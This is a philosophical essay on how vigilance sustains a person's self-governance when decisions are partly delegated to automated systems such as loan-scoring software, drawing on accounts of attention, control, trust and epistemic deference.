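# Vigilance and self-governance when decisions are partly delegated to automated systems

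## What vigilance and self-governance mean when a system makes suggestions

Vigilance is the capacity to notice considerations that bear on what one is doing, and to respond to them, when they matter. A cook shows it when she smells the onions starting to burn while she is on the telephone and turns down the gas. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people with little attention to spare still manage to act on their own plans and values. It also bears on the many decisions that now start from a machine's suggestion. For example, hospital software warns a clinician that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or a filter cuts 250 job applicants down to the five or six whom a manager will interview. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses both cases and examines what happens to the autonomy of the person who decides. The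 suggestion is usually good enough to follow, but if that person would never notice when it isn't, it is hard to say how far the decision was their own.

### Governing oneself

Autonomy is at root self-government, as Rubel, Castro and Pham put it in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021). People govern themselves when they work out what matters to them and use their own values, commitments and judgement to decide how to act. Some philosophers think that autonomy involves more. Marina Oshana, for example, argues that it also depends on a person's social standing and the options available to them. Buijsman and his co-authors treat self-governance as the core that the rival accounts share.

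Self-governance is usually said to have two conditions, competence and authenticity, and the philosopher John Christman gives a well-known account of both. Competence covers what a person needs to act on her values. She must have some values and commitments, be able to form and carry out intentions that serve them, and be able to reflect on them critically. This involves memory, planning and self-control. For example, a father might resolve to be home for his daughter's bedtime but lose track of time at work and miss it three evenings out of five. Nobody forced him to stay, and he has not changed his mind about bedtime, but he falls short on competence in this part of his life.

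Authenticity concerns whether a person's values are her own. Christman's test is whether she would find a value incompatible with her sense of who she is if she reflected at length on it and on how she came to hold it. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee who is so useful to her employer that he keeps promoting equally qualified colleagues instead of her. In time she decides that management jobs are not very attractive anyway, because of the long hours and the unfamiliar people. She can plan and act on that preference, but she formed it because she was never given the chance, and she might disown it if she realized this.

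Both conditions can hold in one part of life and fail in another. Rubel and colleagues call this the difference between global and local autonomy. Most questions about machine suggestions are local, because they concern whether a person governs a particular decision. A local loss isn't always bad. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. A person can also have the capacity for self-governance without exercising it. This is true of a hostage, who is prevented from exercising it, and of someone who is free to think about a decision but doesn't.

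### Handing over part of a decision

A decision support system produces output, such as an alert, score, recommendation or draft, that a person uses in making a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes such systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as ones that recommend without making the final decision. Using one is partial delegation, because the user lets the system do some of the work but keeps the authority to accept, change or reject the result. It is easy to underestimate how much she delegates. As the EDPS points out, the system has already determined which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them before she receives a recommendation.

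Engineers have graded such divisions of labour for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment at a distance. For AI agents, software that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Each level is defined by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. "Autonomy" here is a property of the machine, the extent to which its designers let it run without the user, and has little to do with Christman's conditions. Feng and colleagues insist that it is a design choice, since developers can make even a very capable agent ask before every step.

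When a system only suggests, nothing happens until the person acts. A self-driving car whose driver has to stay attentive keeps acting unless the driver intervenes, so doing nothing amounts to consent. An agent may carry out many steps between contacts with its user. In Feng and colleagues' running example, someone asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An agent at the approver level draws up the plan, picks the datasets, skips the articles it cannot open, and contacts the user only for a password or to confirm the format of the report. At the observer level, the agent does not contact the user, who has an activity log and an off-switch.

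These arrangements require different things of the person. A faulty suggestion is still in front of her when she decides, but if an agent chooses the wrong dataset at an early step, all its later work may depend on that choice, and the finished report may still look sound.

### The loan officer

A hypothetical loan officer decides 40 applications a day. For each one, a scoring system shows her a score and a recommendation to approve or refuse. She has the applicant's file and can accept, change or reject the recommendation. In 5% of applications the recommendation is wrong, and following it would mean refusing someone who can repay or lending to someone who cannot. Nothing on the screen shows her which recommendations are wrong.

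That makes two wrong recommendations on an average day, or ten in a five-day week. If the errors are independent, about one day in eight has none (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13), and she has no way of knowing which days those are. In an eight-hour day she has twelve minutes per application, before subtracting breaks. If she simply agreed with every recommendation, she would be right 38 times out of 40 on average, possibly more often than she would be unaided.

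Suppose one of today's two errors is a recommendation to refuse an applicant whose income was low last year. But she spent most of that year on parental leave, and a letter in the file shows that she is back on full salary.

Although the figures are hypothetical, the setting is fairly ordinary. The EDPS reports that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and credit lending decisions. It gave only some of them a system's recommendations, to find out how well people override biased advice.

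### One word, several meanings

Klösch, Zeitlhofer and Ipsiroglu (2022) argue in *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* that few terms in psychology, physiology and sleep research have caused more confusion than "vigilance". The neurologist Henry Head used it in 1923 for an organism's ability to reorganise itself after injury. Psychiatrists speak of hypervigilance in patients who perceive harmless things as threats. These two uses have little bearing on the loan officer, but three others are relevant.

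In experimental psychology, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review, defines vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical stimuli. It distinguishes this from arousal and alertness, which are general states of readiness not directed at anything in particular. Its example is a driver on a long, straight highway with hardly any traffic, who must still brake when the cars ahead do. The review uses "sustained attention" for tasks that need more intense processing, such as driving through a city at rush hour, although many psychologists use the two terms interchangeably. This line of research goes back to Norman Mackworth's wartime work on radar operators. Its best-known finding is the vigilance decrement, which means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them. A psychologist would want to know whether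 the loan officer is as likely to spot an odd recommendation at four in the afternoon as at nine in the morning. Her job is only partly like the highway drive, since the errors are rare but every file needs active reading.

Philosophers of action use "vigilance" more broadly. For Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, vigilance is what enables moral and practical reasons for acting to come to mind when a person needs them. Murray, in *Bringing self-control into the future*, analyses it as monitoring for information that bears on one's plans and keeping that information active until the task is done. Vigilance in this sense does not require an external signal. The officer already knows how parental leave affects an annual income figure, and she is vigilant if that knowledge comes to mind as she looks at the file and changes what she does.

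Epistemologists, who study knowledge and its sources, use the word in a third way. Epistemic vigilance is a readiness to notice signs that someone who gives us information is mistaken or misleading. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) is the classic statement of the idea, and it concerns human speakers. An officer would apply the same vigilance to software by noticing that the system handles career breaks badly and giving its scores less weight in those cases.

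All three senses of vigilance involve a kind of readiness. Vigilance lets a person with limited attention notice in time when something becomes important while she is busy with something else. In any of these senses, it can fail without her deciding to let it.

A person can be vigilant in one sense and not in another. One officer may be as alert at four in the afternoon as at nine in the morning and catch every score outside the normal range, yet never consider whether parental leave has affected an applicant's income. A colleague may know all about the system's faults but be too drowsy to watch for them. If a manager calls both problems "poor vigilance" and orders more rest breaks, the colleague may improve, but the first officer needs to learn what an income figure can leave out.

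The same slippage affects how people read the evidence. In a laboratory vigilance task, participants know what the signal looks like, and the experimenter can count the misses. The officer has no comparable description of what a wrong recommendation looks like. A fall in detections over half an hour therefore does not establish, without further argument, how often she fails to think of relevant reasons. The two failures also differ morally, because missing a blip on a screen is a matter of performance, whereas saying that someone did not think of what she owed an applicant comes close to blaming her.

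The philosophers' sense of vigilance bears more directly on self-governance than the others, because it covers whatever a person's own values make relevant. For the loan officer, attention to rare signals and wariness toward sources matter mostly because they support this kind of vigilance.

### Distrust, checking and the power to override

Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of ordinary trust, and so reject the idea that being vigilant means being suspicious. Suspicion of every recommendation would also serve the officer badly. She would discount 38 sound ones along with the two bad ones, and would take no more account of the letter in the file than if she had accepted everything.

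Vigilance does not require constant checking either. An officer who worked through every application from scratch would have delegated nothing, and twelve minutes would not be enough. Murray and Vargas observe that a person can keep information available without holding it in mind, for example by writing a note or setting a reminder. The officer could stick a note reading "career breaks?" on the monitor. A person can also check without being vigilant, for example by ticking twenty boxes on a form while thinking about something else.

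An employer can grant the formal power to override a system simply by writing it into a job description. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS found that heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidance on when to override left them little chance to use it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser in one of those offices might have noticed that a category was wrong and let it stand, while another who was free to change it might not have checked it.

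This is why vigilance and human oversight need separate names. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people monitor an automated system, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Vigilance is a capacity of the people working within those arrangements, which can support it or, as in Poland, make it useless.

The loan officer's case raises three questions. Why should vigilance matter for her agency if she could follow the system blindly and be right 95% of the time? How does vigilance lapse in someone who is competent and means well? And what does the concept add to debates about human oversight, where regulators and engineers already discuss training, explanations and the authority to intervene at length?

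## How vigilance keeps a delegated decision one's own

A loan officer who accepted every recommendation would still be right about 38 times out of 40. Murray and Vargas's account of how people usually remember to act on their commitments helps show what she would be missing. Their main example is a man who promises to buy bourbon and then forgets and walks past the shop, but with a few added steps, the account also fits someone reading recommendations on a screen.

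### From limited attention to vigilance

People cannot take in everything around them or keep all their plans in mind at once. Murray and Vargas see two problems here. At any given moment, a person has to pick out what is relevant. Over a day or a year, she has to act on many commitments, each at the right time, without constantly thinking about all of them.

People handle familiar situations largely by habit, using fast, automatic processing that takes little effort. Slower, controlled processing overrides the habitual response when it would be a poor one. Murray and Vargas attribute the override to what cognitive scientists call the cognitive control system. This system monitors for conflicts between demands on the same limited resources and resolves them by favouring one response over the other. It also stores tasks that a person means to do later and ties them to cues, so that perceiving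 a cue reactivates the stored task.

Suppose the loan officer resolved last month, after a complaint, to look twice at applicants who have been on leave. She is on her twenty-fifth file of the day. The score is low and she is about to click "refuse", but a letter in the file contains the word "leave". If all goes well, she notices the word and remembers her resolution, which conflicts with her habit of clicking, and she shifts her attention from the score to the letter. But she may miss the word, or see it without remembering her resolution.

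For Murray and Vargas, vigilance belongs to the person, although in human beings it depends on this control system. A person's values, knowledge and experience shape her vigilance, so two equally alert officers may notice different things in the same file. Murray and Vargas think the system is part of what a person's control consists of, with no second controller behind it, so they consider it misplaced to ask who controls the system. They admit that this assumes a view of action that some philosophers reject.

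Vigilance has two roles in self-governance. It makes people aware of the features of a situation that bear on what they are doing, and it makes them sensitive to those features when they deliberate. A person can be aware of a feature without being sensitive to it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's, but he gives this fact no weight and follows the label because the system has generally worked well for him.

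### Being the person one means to be

Murray and Vargas also explain that people should care about this kind of self-control because it enables them to live up to norms that come from their idea of who they are and hope to be. For example, someone who wants to be a loving parent needs to be able to sense what the child needs, and has to use that ability reliably. Murray and Vargas give more weight to how reliable people are than to how reliable they believe they are, since people often misjudge their own abilities. An officer who considers herself a fair lender is mistaken if she would notice only one leave letter in ten.

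On this account, people control themselves when they have the relevant capacities and nothing seriously impedes them from using those capacities. Self-control can therefore change with the setting. If a bank cut the officer's time per file from twelve minutes to three, she might have less control over her lending decisions even though she had not changed.

In later work, Murray extends the account to action over time. He argues that self-control involves more than resisting temptation, which is how psychologists and philosophers often treat it. In his example, a father forgets to take his daughter to daycare and drives straight to work, and she dies as a result. Nothing tempted him and he had not stopped caring about her, but he lost track of his plan while following a routine. Murray argues that even a perfectly virtuous creature without temptations would need vigilance if it had several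 goals and a limited mind.

Of the two parts of vigilance, monitoring for relevant information and maintaining the plan, Murray identifies self-control with maintenance. Both parts can concern the present or the future, which gives four ways to fail. The loan officer could fail in all of them:

| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | The leave letter does not remind her of her resolution. | She promises to read every file closely and also to clear 60 a day. |
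| **Maintenance** | She starts the morning checking for career breaks but by noon is just clicking. | She leaves all the complicated files until the end of the day, when she will have no time for them. |

Murray uses a model from neuroscience, the expected value of control, to explain why people lapse into routine:

EVC(signal, state) = [Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

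The "signal" is a particular exertion of control, such as reading a file closely, and the "state" is the situation. The model multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that exertion, adds up the results and subtracts what is lost through the exertion, mainly the chance to pursue other goals in the meantime. After 200 recommendations with no visible problem, close reading may seem to gain the officer very little while keeping her from other goals just as much as before, so she can gradually come to accept every recommendation without deciding to.

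Framing her plan concretely may help her keep to it. Murray cites evidence that people are less likely to abandon concretely structured plans, so "If last year's income is low, look for a leave letter" should last longer than "be careful with income figures". As Murray says, the link between the model and the kinds of vigilance failure is partly speculative, but the account of maintenance could still hold if a better model replaced this one.

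### The argument for delegated decisions

These ideas can be extended to decision support as follows:

1. A person's conduct is self-governed to the extent that it answers to her own values and commitments. If they were different, her conduct would reliably be different too.
2. Because attention is limited, her conduct answers to her commitments only if relevant considerations come to mind when she needs them and affect what she does. The capacity for this is vigilance.
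3. A system's suggestion can depart from her commitments without her being told.
4. When she decides by following suggestions, her conduct continues to answer to her commitments only if she is disposed to notice such departures and respond to them.
5. So a delegated decision remains self-governed only to the extent that she has this disposition.

Premise 2 comes from Murray and Vargas. Premise 1 is close to their view that self-control means reliably living up to one's idea of oneself, but it adds the test of imagining different commitments. Premises 3 and 4 go beyond their account.

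It is hard to deny that suggestions can depart from a user's commitments. Buijsman and colleagues point out that the manager who filters job applicants by machine may be committed to treating them all fairly, while the filter repeats human biases. She would then act against her own values without knowing it. Premise 4 is more doubtful, because it requires that only her own readiness to notice such conflicts can keep her decisions in line with her commitments.

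### The driver who does nothing

A case in Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) suggests that a person who merely accepts a recommendation can still be in control. A driver is coasting downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under his guidance, because he was prepared to intervene if necessary and could have done so more or less effectively. Di Nucci defends this idea in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) and calls guidance a passive form of control.

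By analogy, the officer can accept 38 sound recommendations unchanged and still govern those decisions. If the driver fell asleep on a straight road, the car might follow the same path, but he would no longer be guiding it. Frankfurt's two conditions also explain what was wrong in the Polish employment offices whose managers prohibited overrides. An adviser there could be prepared to object to a category but was not in a position to change it.

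The philosopher Al Mele objects that the driver must have some desire or intention about the car's motion, since otherwise he would have nothing to be satisfied with. Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that the driver could have such an intention. The driver may intend only to get home, and let the car coast because coasting doesn't interfere with that. Whoever is right, the officer needs a standing aim, such as lending fairly to people who can repay, or no recommendation could seem wrong to her. She doesn't need a new intention for each of the 40 files.

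*Agentially Controlled Action* raises a more serious problem, which is that being able to intervene in a movement isn't enough to control it. People can hold or slow their breath whenever they like, but most of the time the brainstem regulates their breathing, and it seems wrong to say that they control it then. The article concludes that people control a movement only when they actually influence it as it unfolds.

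This counts against an officer who could open any file but never does, but it counts less against a vigilant one, who compares each recommendation she reads with what she knows and cares about, even on a day when she changes nothing. The coasting driver is presumably watching the road too. A strict reader of the article could reply that watching does not influence the car. But whether the officer governs her decisions depends on how she reaches them, and her reading influences that because it is part of why she lets a recommendation stand.

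The analogy is limited because Frankfurt was asking what distinguishes an action from a mere bodily movement, and acting requires less than self-governance. The officer performs an action whenever she clicks "refuse", however distracted she is. Frankfurt's approach is also disputed as an account of action, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the versions developed so far are problematic. The driver case still supports the claim that someone can be in charge of a process without changing its course.

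### An adviser who happens to be right

Suppose two officers work through the same files on a day when every recommendation is correct. One would have caught an error, and the other would have accepted anything, but both make the same 40 correct decisions.

Murray and Vargas do not rule on cases of this kind. In a footnote they set aside lucky successes, such as that of a man who remembers his errand only because a stray cosmic ray hits him. But their emphasis on reliability suggests that the first officer is good at lending fairly, while the second only happened to do so.

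A system that is right 95% of the time isn't merely lucky, however, and one can imagine a system that always matched the second officer's standards. Even then, her decisions would not respond to changes in her values. Suppose she comes to think that current salary should count for more than last year's income. If she were vigilant, some of her decisions would change. As things are, they would stay the same until somebody altered the software. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (2025), which follows Daniel Dennett in understanding autonomy as self-control, draws a related contrast. A recommender system can increase people's self-control by filtering information for them, but it can also act as a form of remote control.

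Good results do not by themselves make an officer's decisions her own. It doesn't follow that less self-governance is always a loss overall, since an inattentive officer with an excellent system may well treat applicants better than a vigilant officer with a poor one. For many choices, it is also reasonable to think that a person whose decisions always match her values has everything worth wanting. Hardly anyone would feel less autonomous because a route planner chose the street they would have chosen themselves.

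### Binding oneself to an adviser

Suppose a woman knows that she panics when share prices fall. She hires an investment adviser and tells him to ignore any order to sell that she gives within a month of a crash. After that she pays no attention to individual trades, and she would not notice if one went against her wishes. Premise 4 implies that she no longer governs what happens to her savings. But she set up this arrangement because of her values, and it probably serves them better than her own vigilance would during a crash.

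Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational. Their main example is a system that reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people cannot check at all or within a reasonable time. They add that human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong, because vigilance can be directed at the arrangement rather than at every trade or recommendation. The investor needs to be ready to notice if the adviser stops following her instructions, or if retirement or a new child means that the plan no longer suits her. This also weakens the conclusion, which is now that a delegated decision remains a person's own only if she is disposed to notice departures from her commitments, either in the case at hand or in the arrangement that covers it.

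This can take very little attention. In *Vigilance and mind wandering*, Murray distinguishes keeping a task in mind from leaving it until a cue brings it back, as a cook does by setting a timer. Relying on a cue still involves some commitment. Someone who plans to buy milk at five should not agree to meet a friend at the bar then. For the investor, a yearly review in the calendar might be enough, but only if it would show what matters to her. A review that covers only returns would not show that the adviser has been buying shares in companies she objects to.

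The case is less clear if she binds herself so tightly that she can never notice a problem or undo the arrangement, even if the original decision was entirely her own. If self-governance depends on her present commitments, she has since lost it in this area, but she may still have it if a plan can carry her authority forward in time. The argument from vigilance doesn't establish which view is right.

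The loan officer's position differs from the investor's because her employer chose the system and gave her the authority to reject its recommendations, presumably expecting her to use it sometimes. The system's errors also affect applicants who never agreed to the arrangement. She could still decide, after careful thought, to accept every recommendation, and that policy might be her own. But if she then refused the applicant who had been on parental leave, the refusal would reflect her general decision to rely on the system rather than a judgement about that person.

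### Part of self-governance or a safeguard for it?

Vigilance could be related to self-governance in several ways. It might cause self-governance, by helping to bring about conduct that fits a person's values. It might only protect self-governance, as a smoke alarm protects a house, so that someone without vigilance risks losing self-governance but may still have it. Or vigilance might be part of self-governance, so that someone without it is already less than fully self-governing.

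These views differ about the day without errors. If vigilance only causes or protects self-governance, the inattentive officer took a risk that day, but her decisions may still have been fully self-governed. If vigilance is part of self-governance, her decisions were not fully self-governed, even though nothing went wrong.

Murray takes the last view and writes that vigilance "partially constitutes a global capacity for effective self-governance". People have many goals and few mental resources, so to pursue those goals together they need some way to manage the information each one requires. This is convincing about a person's life as a whole, and probably about a job. But a claim about a general capacity doesn't imply that every decision made in an inattentive moment fails to be self-governed. If the officer daydreams while approving a flawless application that she would have approved however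 closely she read it, she loses very little self-governance.

The most plausible position is therefore that vigilance mostly protects a person from mistakes in a single, easy decision, but looks more like part of self-governance over a long run of decisions. This is because cases will come up that nobody foresaw, and her commitments have to guide those decisions too.

Philosophers who think that self-governance consists in acting on motives one endorses could say that vigilance only helps those motives prevail and is not itself part of self-governance. If they are right, the bank could replace the officer's vigilance with a second algorithm that checks the first, and she would lose nothing as long as it caught as many errors. If vigilance is part of self-governance, the change might reduce the bank's mistakes but leave her governing less of her own work, though the bank might still be right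 to make it.

### When a person's own standards shift

The argument so far depends on the assumptions that the person can tell when something seems wrong and that her values stay her own. Buijsman and colleagues give reasons to doubt both.

The first doubt concerns metacognition, people's ability to monitor and control their own thinking. Metacognition produces feelings of certainty, doubt, error or ease, which people use to decide when to rely on a tool and when to question it. If these feelings stop matching how well someone is actually doing, she can no longer tell whether her decisions advance her values. Buijsman and colleagues consider this a loss of competence and blame it largely on systems that do not indicate when they are likely to fail.

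Their point fits the account of vigilance because Murray includes metacognition among the processes that vigilance draws on. People often open the file because they have a vague sense that something is off. But after thirty recommendations, an officer may feel confident simply because the work has gone smoothly.

The second doubt concerns authenticity. People's values change over time, and philosophers disagree about which changes are authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose, as a minimal condition, that the person must be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They worry that decision support may cause many small changes that nobody notices.

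They cite two experiments in particular. Vicente and Matute gave people biased AI help in classifying medical images. The participants made more errors than people without help, and kept making more after the help was withdrawn. Jakesch and colleagues had people write posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that was biased one way or the other. The posts tended to follow the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions the writers gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

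This evidence shows that people can absorb a bias without noticing it, but not yet that their values change. The image study measured errors in a single unaided task shortly after the help ended, and opinions about social media aren't central commitments for most people. Buijsman and colleagues expect the effects to last and accumulate, but present this as a hypothesis.

If they are right, the argument from vigilance has a gap, because a vigilant person checks decisions against whatever values she holds at the time. Suppose that after a year of low scores for people with career breaks, the loan officer has come to see such breaks as a sign of unreliability. She reads the parental-leave letter carefully and sees no reason not to refuse. She notices no departure from her commitments because they have shifted towards the system's scores. To guard against this, she would have to watch for changes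 in her own standards, for example by deciding some files before she sees the score and comparing her reasons with those she gave a year ago.

Buijsman and colleagues do not apply these worries to every loss of autonomy, as their example of the programmer with a coding assistant showed. They add that relying on technology for one task often gives people more autonomy to pursue larger goals. Programmers make decisions too, so it is not always clear which losses are harmless and which are serious. A loss seems most likely to be harmless when the person hands over a means to her goal and can still judge the result by her own standards. A programmer can usually test whether the code runs, while the loan officer may never find out that an applicant she refused would have repaid.

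### Whether deference itself undermines autonomy

Many of the cases above involve someone who fails to notice something, but Jovchevski and colleagues are more interested in people who see evidence against a system's output, or even conclude that it is wrong, and follow it anyway. They call this epistemic deference, meaning that a person treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own simply because it comes from the system. They offer three arguments that such deference can make an action less autonomous.

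Two of the arguments are proceduralist, meaning they are based on the view that an action is autonomous if the beliefs and desires behind it were formed in the right way and fit together, whatever their content. The first is about consistency. A system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that it has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, and he knows both are warning signs. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign, yet discharges the patient without follow-up because he believes the system has more authority on the matter. Proceduralists usually require that people not act on beliefs they could easily recognize as incompatible, so Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that the discharge is not autonomous.

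They admit that the argument doesn't cover people who are unsure of their own judgement and trust the system more, since these people may be deferring rationally. But even the confident radiologist is a problem for it. He can consistently believe that the signs point to cancer and that the system is right more often than he is in cases like this one. Taking both into account, he might conclude that the nodule is probably benign. His beliefs conflict with his action only if he still thinks, all things considered, that the patient needs follow-up. He is then acting against his best judgement, which is probably much rarer than ordinary deference.

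The second proceduralist argument is about revising one's beliefs. People trust a system because they think its outputs are usually correct, so evidence of errors should reduce their trust. If it never does, Jovchevski and colleagues suspect that the trust isn't held autonomously. They accept that a single error need not change anyone's mind, especially about a system that everyone expects to fail occasionally. Their concern is with trust that stays the same when errors recur.

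They do not say how many errors are enough, which is hard to determine in the loan officer's case. If she caught ten errors in a week of 200 applications, her trust should not change, because a 95% accurate system would produce ten on average. If she caught thirty, the error rate would be 15% and she ought to reconsider. But she can count only the errors she discovers. An officer who defers to the system on almost everything will discover few, so her steady trust may be a reasonable response to the little evidence she has. It is also debatable whether ignoring evidence makes a person less autonomous or just less reasonable. Stubborn people often ignore evidence, and few would say that they do not govern themselves.

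The third argument draws on substantivist views, which hold that autonomy also requires certain attitudes, such as regarding oneself as a legitimate authority on one's own decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that workplaces can weaken this attitude. People tend to see computer output as objective. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students judged the same advice to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser. Many organisations also require staff to justify disagreeing with a system but not agreeing with it. As people disagree less, they get less practice and lose confidence in their own judgement. When they eventually defer despite contrary evidence, they may no longer see themselves as entitled to decide.

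Jovchevski and colleagues consider this the strongest of their arguments, and it does cover something the other two leave out. An officer who has to write a page of justification for every override may slowly stop thinking of the decisions as hers to make, even if her beliefs are consistent. But deference is weak evidence of that attitude. A family doctor who follows a specialist's advice against her own first impression doesn't stop seeing herself as a competent doctor as a result. She may see deciding when to defer as part of her job.

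The substantivist argument is also in tension with a distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw themselves. They say that people who defer because they fear professional penalties are responding to institutional incentives, not showing automation bias. Yet the substantivist argument relies heavily on institutional pressure. They could answer that the pressure gradually changes how people see themselves, until they would defer even without it. This psychological claim is plausible, but the 1998 experiment doesn't test it, because it measured how students rated advice, not how they regarded their own authority.

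## Whether one can trust a system and stay vigilant

The case for vigilance so far leaves out its drawbacks. Much of the benefit of relying on something comes from no longer having to think about it. In *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, the United Nations University recommends that everyone, from heads of state to people asking a chatbot for personal advice, make a habit of verifying what AI systems produce. The loan officer can be vigilant without verifying every file, but even being ready to doubt the scoring system may be hard to combine with trusting it.

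### Trust that stops asking

Many philosophers hold that people can trust only other people and can merely rely on things. They follow Annette Baier, who distinguished trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal. A teacher might leave for class each day when a colleague walks past her door. If he stayed home one day, she would be disappointed, but if he had promised to knock, she would feel betrayed.

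Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can also have a kind of trust in objects, which is to rely on them without thinking about whether they are reliable. A nervous novice on a climbing wall depends on the rope as much as an expert does, but she keeps testing it and reassuring herself. One training method has beginners jump off just above their last anchor point until they are bored with falling. They probably already knew that modern ropes hardly ever break, but the practice makes them confident enough to stop thinking about the rope and concentrate on the climb. Nguyen trusts his online calendar in the same way. He goes to whatever it lists, and when it shows no alert, he assumes he has nowhere to be.

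Nguyen analyses trust as an attitude made up of two dispositions: to accept immediately that something will do its job, and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. He models the analysis on Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to be deflected from that intention. Trust can still give way, but only to reasons stronger than those that would ordinarily count against a belief. For example, people do not stop trusting the pavement because of one uneven paving stone.

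People need to take some things for granted because their minds are limited. Nobody can hold a long chain of reasoning in mind, so people build on conclusions they remember without going through the evidence again. Nguyen thinks that trust lets people rely on things outside themselves in a similar way. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added what. Trust extends their agency because the list becomes part of how they act. This also explains why people react more sharply when their phone goes wrong than when a bookshelf collapses.

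Nguyen's argument is a strong challenge to the demand for vigilance because it shares a premise with the argument that vigilance keeps a decision one's own, namely that attention is limited. Nguyen infers that people must stop questioning many of the things they depend on. If the loan officer trusts the software to add up an applicant's debts, she has more time to consider whether the loan would suit him.

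Nguyen does not recommend trusting everything. He compares trust to open borders between countries, which bring both efficiency and vulnerability, and he calls people technologically gullible if they build new devices into their lives too readily. This advice is mainly about what to start trusting, and it offers less protection against a system that changes later. Nguyen himself points out that Google Search could change without its users knowing, in which case part of their agency would have changed too.

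### Why it is hard to trust slightly less

The officer might try to compromise by trusting the system a little less. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, doubts that people can adjust their trust so finely. He is writing about trust in people, and unlike Nguyen he thinks a car that fails to start disappoints its owner without betraying her.

Levy discusses two deceptions in academic life. In 2017 and 2018, three authors submitted 20 hoax articles to journals, which had accepted seven by the time the project came to light. In 2020, a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of COVID-19, and later admitted inventing her. Some people who had believed in the professor said they should have known. Levy thinks they had behaved responsibly, because knowledge depends on trust. A 2015 physics paper on the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, and none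 of them could have verified everyone else's contribution. A scientist who tried to check all the work she relied on would have no time for her own, and would often lack the expertise to check it.

Levy reconciles trust with vigilance by distinguishing two forms of vigilance. In implicit vigilance, listeners monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence without being aware of it, which leaves trust intact. Explicit vigilance is deliberate checking, which destroys trust. For example, parents who install cameras to check on a friend who is babysitting don't really trust her. People could try to sharpen only their implicit vigilance, for instance by reading about retracted papers every day, but Levy expects this would also make them consciously suspicious.

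Suspicion then tends to grow, because most evidence about trustworthiness is ambiguous. Someone looking for deceit may see friendliness as manipulation, shyness as guilt and confidence as overcompensation. The invented professor illustrated posts about her own activities with stock photos. This looked damning in hindsight, but a real person hiding from her employer might have done the same. Since most people are honest, Levy concludes that a stricter standard would probably reject more honest speakers than frauds.

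His argument is less convincing for a credit score than for a colleague, because a score has no manner to reinterpret and a bank can count at least some of the score's errors. The officer could decide to look closely at every file that mentions a career break without becoming suspicious of the rest.

Levy also limits his conclusion to networks that work well, where fraud stays rare enough for the benefits of trust to outweigh the harm. In such networks other people expose deceptions, and this feedback adjusts everyone's implicit vigilance. The officer gets much less feedback, since she rarely learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Even in science, Levy's condition may be getting harder to meet. *Scientific slop* returns to the hoax articles and argues that AI now lets scientists themselves produce large numbers of plausible, polished claims that nobody has verified. If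 that happens widely, reviewers will have less reason to take papers at face value.

### How people judge a source

Levy's account relies mostly on implicit monitoring, so much depends on what that monitoring can detect. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source of a claim from vigilance towards its content.

A reliable source has to be competent, meaning that it has accurate information, and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share that information. Both can vary with the topic and the situation. For example, Joan may be generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people this precisely takes effort, so listeners also rely on general impressions. In Willis and Todorov's experiment, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second gave trustworthiness ratings that had a correlation of 0.73 with those of people who could look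 as long as they liked. This shows that the impressions form quickly, but not that they are accurate. Even trained people find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour. A source's past accuracy is a better guide, and children as young as three take it into account.

Checking content takes less effort than it might seem, because a listener already has to bring related beliefs to mind to understand a claim, and those beliefs can reveal an inconsistency. Suppose a man believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. He knows that medical training takes many years, so he has to doubt either Lucy or his belief about Gil's job. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence. A listener will correct his own belief if it is weak and the source seems authoritative.

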